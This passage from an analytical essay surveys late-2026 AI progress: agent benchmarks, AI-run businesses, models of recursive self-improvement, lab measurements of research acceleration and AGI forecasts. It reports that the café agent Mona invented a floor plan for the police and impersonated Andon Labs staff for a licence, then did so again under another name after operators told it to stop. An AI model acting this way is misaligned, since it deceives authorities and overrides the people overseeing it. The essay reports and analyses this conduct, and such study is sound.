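Other tests involve longer and less structured work. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business. Models typically finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 in mid-2026. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The benchmark is a slightly odd measure of business sense, since the best strategy involves pressuring suppliers until stock is almost free. Some newer models have scored worse because their training discourages ruthless tactics.

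AA-Briefcase, released around the beginning of July 2026, sets a month of work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. A model has to search thousands of disorganized files and balance the demands of different people in the company. Claude Fable met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time, but this is a very strict standard. If a month's work had 50 requirements and a model met each one 93% of the time, it would meet all 50 in about 3% of attempts. An employer might find such a model quite useful, provided someone could spot the three or four requirements it missed.

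### A real café and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put agents in charge of real businesses. The agent Mona manages a café in Stockholm, and Luna, which runs on Claude, manages a shop in San Francisco. The agents hire staff, order stock, find customers and deal with the authorities.

Mona arranged electricity and broadband and hired two baristas, whom it manages through messages. It also applied to the police for permission to put seats outside, using a floor plan it had made up. To get an alcohol licence, it posed as an Andon Labs employee, and after its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, so the café had no food. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café can't cook them.

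Luna was reasonably good at daily operations but did almost no long-term planning. When it ordered too many toilet seats for the shop's bathroom, it put the extras on sale.

| | Café | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Time open by July 2026 | 2 months | About 3 months |
| Bank balance at the start | $18,000 | $94,000 |
| Bank balance in July 2026 | $2,000 | $64,000 |

Both businesses were losing money, but the losses are hard to interpret. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, and high rent explains most of what the shop lost. Andon Labs had no similar café with a human manager to compare against, and two businesses are too few to show much about averages. The individual mistakes are better evidence, because a competent manager might lose money on rent but wouldn't invent a floor plan for the police.

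Wiblin, who reviewed these experiments for 80,000 Hours, described the trend as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". The experiments predate the autumn's models. Those models would probably do better, but even they fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Whether the difference is shrinking

Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions for predicting AI's effects, and he thinks existing tests can't answer it. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at clean tasks and 10% better at messy ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task.

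GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show why the answer depends on the scale. Both compare a model's work with a professional's, but GDPval's tasks are tidier. If we take GDPval's rise as 40% to 95% over ten months, and the Remote Labor Index's as 2.5% to 41.3% over thirteen, the comparison looks like this:

| Measure | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in percentage points | 55 | 39 | GDPval |
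| Success rate multiplied by | 2.4 | 16.5 | Remote Labor Index |
| Failure rate divided by | 12 | 1.7 | GDPval |
| Odds of success multiplied by | About 28 | About 27 | Nearly equal |

The second row can be used to support the claim that messy work is catching up, and the first or third to support the opposite. The odds are probably the fairest of the four measures, because they don't inherently favour a test that starts near zero or one that ends near 100%. By that measure, neither test showed a clearly larger gain, though GDPval's gain took less time and AI models graded its later results.

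The gap can also be measured in time. Human judges found that the best models matched professionals on about 40% of GDPval's tasks in September 2025 and on about 40% of the Remote Labor Index's projects in November 2026. Models therefore reached this level on freelance projects about 14 months later than on well-specified tasks. To see whether this lag is shrinking, you would need to compare the dates at which models reached several other levels, such as 60% and 80%, using the same kind of judge throughout.

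Neither approach works for the café, because it has no success rate to compare. Researchers could compare its profits with those of similar cafés run by human managers, but a reliable answer would require dozens of cafés and a year or more, and by then the models would be out of date. The tasks that are hardest to practise are also the hardest to measure, so progress on them could be better or worse than anyone has noticed.

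### Whether checkable training carries over

Developers may not need a way to train models on messy work if training on checkable work makes them better at everything. Patel describes this as the companies' big bet. They hope that millions of varied checkable tasks will teach a model general habits, such as persisting for weeks and recovering from mistakes, which it could apply to a court case or a new business. If this works, more of the same training could be enough for AGI. If it doesn't, Wiblin expects models that are superhuman at programming but still mediocre at running a small company.

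Patel doubts that the carry-over is strong. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei that models may do worse on long texts when their training used shorter ones. If training on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, Patel asks, how would office exercises prepare it to build a company? The question is fair, but Amodei's remark is weak evidence because he was explaining a technical problem with text length. A model can have that problem and still have learned general habits of planning.

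The companies must have much better evidence, because they can train a model with and without a set of tasks and compare the results. Wiblin complained in July that none of them had published such results, and that outsiders still knew almost nothing about how large the effect is. Academic experiments on smaller models have had mixed results and don't settle the question.

Comparisons between finished models suggest that the benefit is real but limited. A version of Astra solved ten important open problems in August, and the model OpenAI released a month later failed about four in five freelance projects. Great ability in mathematics evidently didn't bring similar ability in animation and design. Understanding AI takes seriously the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

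Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index as the models just before it, which could be a sign of stronger carry-over. But Anthropic could also have trained it on similar projects, with people or other models grading the results. That would be a very valuable incremental fix, but because it would improve one kind of work directly, it would give little reason to expect the next version of Mona to stop inventing floor plans.

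## Whether gradual improvement can become an abrupt transition

An AI system that can't run a café might still be able to do AI research. Its research could lead to a better system, which would do the research faster. This process is called recursive self-improvement. If the feedback is strong enough, a series of ordinary improvements could lead to a sudden transition. Gaps in business sense or visual judgement wouldn't have to be fixed first, because the improved systems could fix them later.

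### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument for an abrupt transition in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

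"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument doesn't say how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build. The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumptions explicit in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His argument has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at the human level.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI above the human level.
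3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is less dramatic than the word "singularity" suggests.

He supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably build AI with a method they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to get something far more intelligent. Neural network training is much easier to extend, and companies have now extended it many times.

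For the third premise, Chalmers also assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that this could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The process would then go on forever, but all the gains together would come to only about 21%.

### Thorstad's objections

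David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that gradual improvement will become an abrupt transition. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single slow component can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources run out. He also thinks that a claim of accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered little.

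One of his main examples is the computer chip. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, which means each researcher was achieving much less.

That example does show diminishing returns, but it supports Thorstad less than it seems to. Over roughly 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. If the chips had been doing the research, and their research effort had grown in proportion to their density, progress would have sped up enormously. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough to cancel the growth in research effort.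 Bloom and colleagues found much steeper diminishing returns in the economy as a whole, so chips may be an unusually favourable case.

Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in some abilities, such as chess. Whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring intelligence.

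### A model of the feedback

Economists have a simple model for working out when such feedback accelerates. Let A be the quality of AI software, R the amount of research effort, and c a constant. The growth rate of A is

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ reflects how much progress speeds up as more researchers are added. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent β reflects how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

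If AI does the research, R grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

g ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ − β is 0.2, this factor is 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If λ − β is −0.2, the factor is 1.15, and each doubling takes about 15% more. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

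| λ − β | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. In the first row, all the doublings after the tenth would together take less than two more years, so the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. No real system can improve infinitely. Thorstad's physical limits would apply at some point, though perhaps only after an enormous improvement.

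Growth can also jump in a way most people would call abrupt, even if it doesn't keep accelerating afterward. Suppose that handing research over to AI makes progress five times as fast overnight, but λ − β is −0.2, so each doubling takes longer than the last. By the time the pace falls back to where it started, the software has improved about 3,000-fold in a little over five years. The same improvement would have taken nearly twelve years at the old pace.

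The important quantity is therefore λ/β, the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. It was about five for chips, but nobody knows it well for AI software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Estimates for some other kinds of software, such as computer vision, were above 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI as a whole, with a median of 1.2.

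Progress could either slow down or speed up within this range. If λ is 0.5, a ratio of 0.4 makes each doubling take 68% longer than the last, and a ratio of 3.6 makes it take 22% less time. At the median, each doubling takes about 6% less time. The estimates are hard to improve because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so the data can't easily separate the two effects. Past ratios also may not last. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, says much depends on how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If it is already close, even a million automated researchers would find little to improve.

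### How one unfixed gap limits the loop

The model treats research as a single kind of work, but an AI company's staff also choose questions, build training tasks, debug failed runs and decide which results to believe. Suppose AI makes a share f of this work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − f). If f is 80%, progress can be at most five times as fast, even if AI does its share of the work instantly, because the remaining 20% still takes as long as before.

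| Share of the work sped up without limit | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 |

A single reasoning gap is enough to stop the loop from running away if it affects a part of research that nobody can skip. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thinks this explains why there has been no explosion so far. In the discussion with Patel, he said that a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work gets stuck where the model's judgement is weaker or it can't check itself. 80,000 Hours adds that staff spend less and less of their time on programming as AI takes it over, and that some long, messy parts of AI research could be automated many years later than programming.

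The same table shows how steady progress could become abrupt. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the maximum, just as going from 0% to 50% does. A company could spend years fixing gaps in its AI researcher for modest gains, then see much larger gains from closing the last few.

The formula also assumes that more of one kind of work can't make up for a lack of another, though often it can, at least partly. For example, a team with poor judgement about which of ten experiments to run can run all ten. Thomas Kwa of METR used economic reasoning to interpret Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, he concluded that coding agents alone plausibly make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The result depends heavily on how well code can replace other work. If research needs code and everything else in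 fixed proportions, the extra code is mostly wasted. If they can partly replace each other, and code has a weight of one third, eight times as much code doubles the output, because 8^(1/3) = 2.

### Computing power for experiments

Running all ten experiments takes ten times the computing power, and AI can't produce chips the way it writes code. In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company's current supply depends on decisions he made in 2024. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he describes the whole industry as short of chips and AI research as "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's AI computing power grows about threefold a year, but the supply of machines that print the most advanced chips grows only about 20% a year.

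Suppose we change the model so that research effort depends equally on the number of researchers, A, and on computing power, K, making R proportional to √(A · K). If K is fixed, R grows only as the square root of A, and growth accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 2. A ratio of 1.2 would be enough for an explosion if researchers and computing power grew together, but it is far too low if only the number of researchers grows. Progress is faster if companies keep adding chips, but construction limits how quickly they can add them.

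Better software can partly make up for limited computing power. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed to train a model also reduces what the next experiment needs, and a good researcher learns more from a small test than a bad one learns from a large one. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and the size of a realistic test keeps growing. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic analysis, the two replaced each other easily. When they took into account that experiments must keep up with the size of the leading models, they found that each was of little use without the other. The data cover only four companies and the two analyses disagree, so the question is still open.

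In a survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months, but only 30% of its computing power. This suggests that they consider computing power scarcer than staff, though both figures are guesses about a hypothetical trade.

### Measurements at three companies

Until late 2026, evidence about the loop came mostly from companies' own statements. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining internal data at Anthropic. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

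*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for the overall speedup were 1.3 or 3.

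METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with much uncertainty. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

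Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of the speed-up would help others go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

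According to thezvi, someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on the unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much larger number from staff. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey in May for its small sample and its framing. The staff figure is still consistent with the company as a whole going twice as fast, which would happen if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

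This is also why a doubling of research speed is weak evidence of an explosion. AI can double the pace of research while nearly half of the work stays as slow as ever, and McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A company that adopts good agents might get faster once and then stay at the new speed. To show that λ is larger than β, researchers would have to find that each doubling of quality took less time than the last while AI did the research, and a year of data is too short for that. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

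OpenAI's report of 18 November instead estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The Russian news site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a rate of 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. This low rate is a weakness in the loop, because the next round of incremental fixes depends on such environments.

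These rates depend on which tasks people choose to delegate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that changes in this choice may explain part of the rise. The rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to delegate easier tasks, and it would understate the improvement if they began delegating harder ones.

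According to the report, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the capabilities index since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. Meanwhile, the amount of work agents do for each researcher has grown 11-fold since May. Some of that work will show up only in later models, but so far the pace of improvement has increased far less than the amount of automated work, as you would expect if something else were the bottleneck.

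The source of research ideas is one candidate for an abrupt transition. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they could name behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher still trusted human judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing, but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

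Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October before the other two reports, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), this finding rests on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, the share of code changes that still needed human work (about 88%), and Google's own index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only a few months of data, a real acceleration of 30% could easily fail to reach significance, so the result is weak evidence that nothing had changed.

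| Company | What the figures measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (METR) | Speed of benchmark gains, including unreleased models | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Most of the key evidence is secret |
| OpenAI | Share of delegated research tasks that agents complete | 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks | Staff choose the tasks |
| OpenAI | Speed of benchmark gains | 16.4 points a year, against 14 for the field | Different periods and versions of the index |
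| Google DeepMind | Speed of benchmark gains, plus a survey of 12 people | 1.3 times the earlier rate, not significant | A few months of data |

Six weeks after the Argon report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had sped up the development of the Gemini models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). His claim does not clearly contradict the report, because he gave no measurement and was talking about newer models than Argon. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he credited much of the improvement to investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and denied any big sudden change. In the industry, "recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from AI that helps its developers to AI that replaces them. Kavukcuoglu was describing the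 first, while most of the argument about an explosion concerns the second.

The measurements all show that AI now does a lot of the work of AI research, but they differ on how much faster the results arrive. Only Anthropic's shows a large effect, which surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

### Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research

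Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models would stay limited until they could learn on the job. In November 2026 he announced that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away.

He hasn't withdrawn his earlier criticism. He still thinks that models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a system which can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't do the job of his video editor. What changed is his view of which gaps have to close first. Patel reasons roughly as follows:

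1. In mathematics, models went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years, because computers can check the answers.
2. They did it largely through great persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, without having to invent new theories.
3. AI research rewards exactly this. A mathematician wants to understand why something is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model.
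4. AI will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers.
5. Automated research will then produce the missing abilities, including learning on the job.

The third step is his most original, and AI research has indeed made most of its progress without deep theory. Patel's example is the transformer. Before 2017, researchers already knew that attention, the mechanism at its core, could pass information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic believes somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. An automated system that tried many combinations might have done so. But we know in hindsight which combination worked, and the example leaves out the many other plausible ones that such a system would also have had to test.

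Patel expects the fifth step to bring as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so his forecast requires roughly a sixfold speed-up. By the bottleneck formula, AI would have to take over at least 83% of research work, and the rest couldn't include computing power for experiments. For Anthropic's doubling, AI would have to take over only 50%.

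### Whether AI research is checkable enough

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to a reader named Jim, who uses AI at work every day and said it wasn't nearly as capable as Patel thought. Patel agreed about ordinary work, but his argument only needs AI to be good at AI research. Jim's experience is therefore evidence against the claim that AGI is already here, but it has little bearing on Patel's argument.

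Cindy Wu's objection is much stronger. Somebody has to define a score before a system can improve it, and the system can raise a badly defined score without making anything better. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measurable ones that can't be gamed. If she is right, Patel's automated share of the research omits the hardest part.

Patel replies that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which has guided pretraining from the beginning. Others are how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematics problems it can solve. He adds that real advances tend to help with many kinds of task. Google's researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for images and much else.

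The history of the transformer is good evidence for his view, but his video game example isn't. ARC-AGI-3 measures almost exactly what that example describes, and GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on it while failing most freelance projects. As Wu's objection predicts, a research system that targeted the benchmark would have reported success with most of the original problem unsolved.

Patel's answer on training data has a similar weakness. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and model-written text, both of which AI researchers can manage without experts in other fields. But the comparison covers only pretraining. Later training still relies on hired experts, and an automated AI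 researcher wouldn't replace a tax adviser or an architect who knows what good work looks like.

Patel himself says that fast progress also depends on repetition. Small training experiments are easy to repeat, but a full-sized training run takes months and a large share of a company's chips. METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model was about as favourable a test as AI research can offer, because a program timed every attempt and each new attempt cost little. Even there, the best models made very little improvement and were poor value beyond a small budget. These models are older than the ones that changed Patel's mind, so repeating the contest with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would directly test whether the leap in mathematics extends to AI research.

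## When people expect AGI, and how their forecasts have held up

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and the AI Futures Project, the group that published the "AI 2027" scenario, both brought forecasts forward. The group's new dates, given in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), are among the earliest from any serious forecaster. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AGI to take longer. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

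Two well-known sceptical forecasts are about a year old. Yarrow Bouchard, who doubts that language models can lead to AGI, wrote one in October 2025, and Marcus wrote the other, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, in November. The Forecasting Research Institute also polls experts and people with strong forecasting records through a panel called LEAP. It last asked them about AGI in April and May 2026, and *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) reports their answer.

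| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would choose over the world's best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with every human cognitive ability | 2028 or 2029 |
| Erdil | AI better than any expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
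| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP panel | AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 |
| Marcus | AGI | Probably not this decade |
| Bouchard | AI that learns, adapts and invents as well as a person | Under 0.1% by October 2032 |

Differences in definition explain less of this range than you might expect. An AI that beat top experts at virtually every task would also meet the LEAP panel's definition, unless it were very expensive to run. Yet the AI Futures Project gives such an AI up to a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's median is 22 years later. The panel answered before most of the year's results in mathematics and before METR's report on Anthropic, so a new poll might well give an earlier date.

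Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much automating AI research would speed up progress. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency will then disappear quickly. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could keep speeding up progress without more chips and data. He puts the probability of a feedback loop that lasts for many orders of magnitude at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agree that people should prepare in much the same way under either estimate.

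Hassabis expects researchers to supply the abilities that are still missing. Marcus thinks language models have structural faults that scaling won't fix. Bouchard also argues that even if someone discovered the right method soon, it could hardly become a working AGI within seven years. One reader answered that an equally sceptical person in 2018 would have ruled out what language models could do by 2025. Bouchard replied that those seven years had brought a lot of progress but not AGI.

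The reader's example makes 0.1% hard to defend, though it doesn't show that AGI is near. Bouchard also said language models were sure to fail at certain tasks, including playing a game they had never seen and producing a new theoretical insight. Within a year, models had mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and proved famous conjectures. Suppose progress like that of 2026 was ten times as likely in a world heading for AGI by 2032 as in one that isn't. Bouchard's odds of 1 to 999 would then become 10 to 999, or about 1%, which is still a very sceptical forecast.

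Forecasts can keep circulating long after they have been revised. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's median for AGI. That figure dates from the turn of the year, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) gives it as a date for superintelligence. By October, the AI Futures Project had already shortened its forecasts in both April and August.

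### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The group's August forecast was about an automated coder, an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple way to estimate when it will arrive. Let u be the factor by which AI already speeds up programmers, so that u − 1 is the extra speed. Suppose the extra speed doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to a factor of U. The wait in months is then

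d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other inputs give other dates, all calculated from August 2026 with U = 20:

| Present speed-up | Doubling time of the extra speed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
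| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The factor of 4 is the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate it. The two lowest factors are the ends of the range in a METR study, and METR thinks they are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Assuming that programmers work four times as fast, rather than 4% faster, moves the date by only about two and a half years. The forecast depends much more on whether the extra speed keeps doubling.

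The full model also includes feedback from automated research. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier, to a median of November 2027. The forecast ranges were wide. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder before May 2030, while Lifland's forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI alone makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their simple extensions of the new trend mostly put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

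This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it. In August, Kokotajlo was also reassured that three methods gave similar dates, but what METR found three months later was nearly impossible under the model.

Researchers also disagree about what caused the speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR is confident that extra training compute wasn't the cause, but spending includes more than training compute. If Imas and Garicano are right, the figure of 1.7 is too high, and the earliest forecasts lose much of their support.

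Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that AI can complete. Both can be right, because the first figure describes the pace of research and the second what an agent can do alone. Making up a factor of 100 would take 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Naam's data from OpenAI suggest that real task lengths are growing more slowly than that.

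### What the surveys asked

The survey result that sceptics quote most often is about how AGI might be reached, not when. According to Voss, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported a survey of 475 researchers in March 2025, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Someone in that 76% who expected a breakthrough the following year would still expect AGI sooner than someone in the other 24% who thought scaling would take until 2060.

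The answer counts against the simplest version of the view that incremental fixes are enough. But it's unclear whether the researchers would have counted added memory, tools or reasoning training as scaling up current approaches. They also answered before almost all of the progress that the two sides now disagree about.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, asks when the first general AI system will be announced. Its definition includes robotic skills, so an AI that could do all office work but couldn't handle objects would not count. *AGI Timelines*, a newsletter, reports that the median forecast in February 2026 was 2031, with a 25% chance of an announcement by about the end of 2027. A copy of the question page on Longterm Wiki, from about the same time, shows 1,800 forecasters and a median of August 2032. Both figures predate the events of the summer and autumn.

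In the autumn, the investor Nathan Benaich published nine forecasts for the coming year in his annual *State of AI Report*. The last reads only "AGI 2027". Jason Lee objects that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would make the prediction right. Benaich scores his own predictions every year. Of his ten previous ones, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

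### Evidence from markets and workplaces

Sceptics also argue that if AI were close to doing all human work, it should already be making companies much more productive, and investors should be preparing for an enormous change.

Bouchard cited a METR experiment in which programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR's newer study found the opposite, a gain of between 4% and 20%, and METR suspects that bias made the study understate the gain. Bouchard's sceptical argument was sound at the time, but the result it relied on has since reversed.

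Figures for whole companies are less impressive. Lewis Silkin's *The Leadership Challenge In AI Transformation* (2026) cites recent surveys by the consultancies McKinsey and PwC. These measure different things from METR's experiments:

| Evidence | Figure | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' speed with AI, in METR's newer study | 1.04 to 1.2 times | Capability, in one occupation |
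| Organisations scaling AI across the business | 44%, up from 38% a year earlier | Adoption |
| Chief executives who report both lower costs and higher revenue from AI | 12% | Adoption, and partly capability |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | Growing about tenfold a year | Both |
| Fund managers who called AI stocks a bubble in October 2025 | 54% | Investors' opinions of share prices |

The 12% is strong evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed business, but weak evidence about AGI, because a company can buy a very capable system without reorganising its work to use it. Anthropic's revenue shows that many customers find its models worth paying for, but it can't be extrapolated far. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, repeats Rob Wiblin's calculation that if one recent growth rate continued, the company's revenue would equal world output by early 2028.

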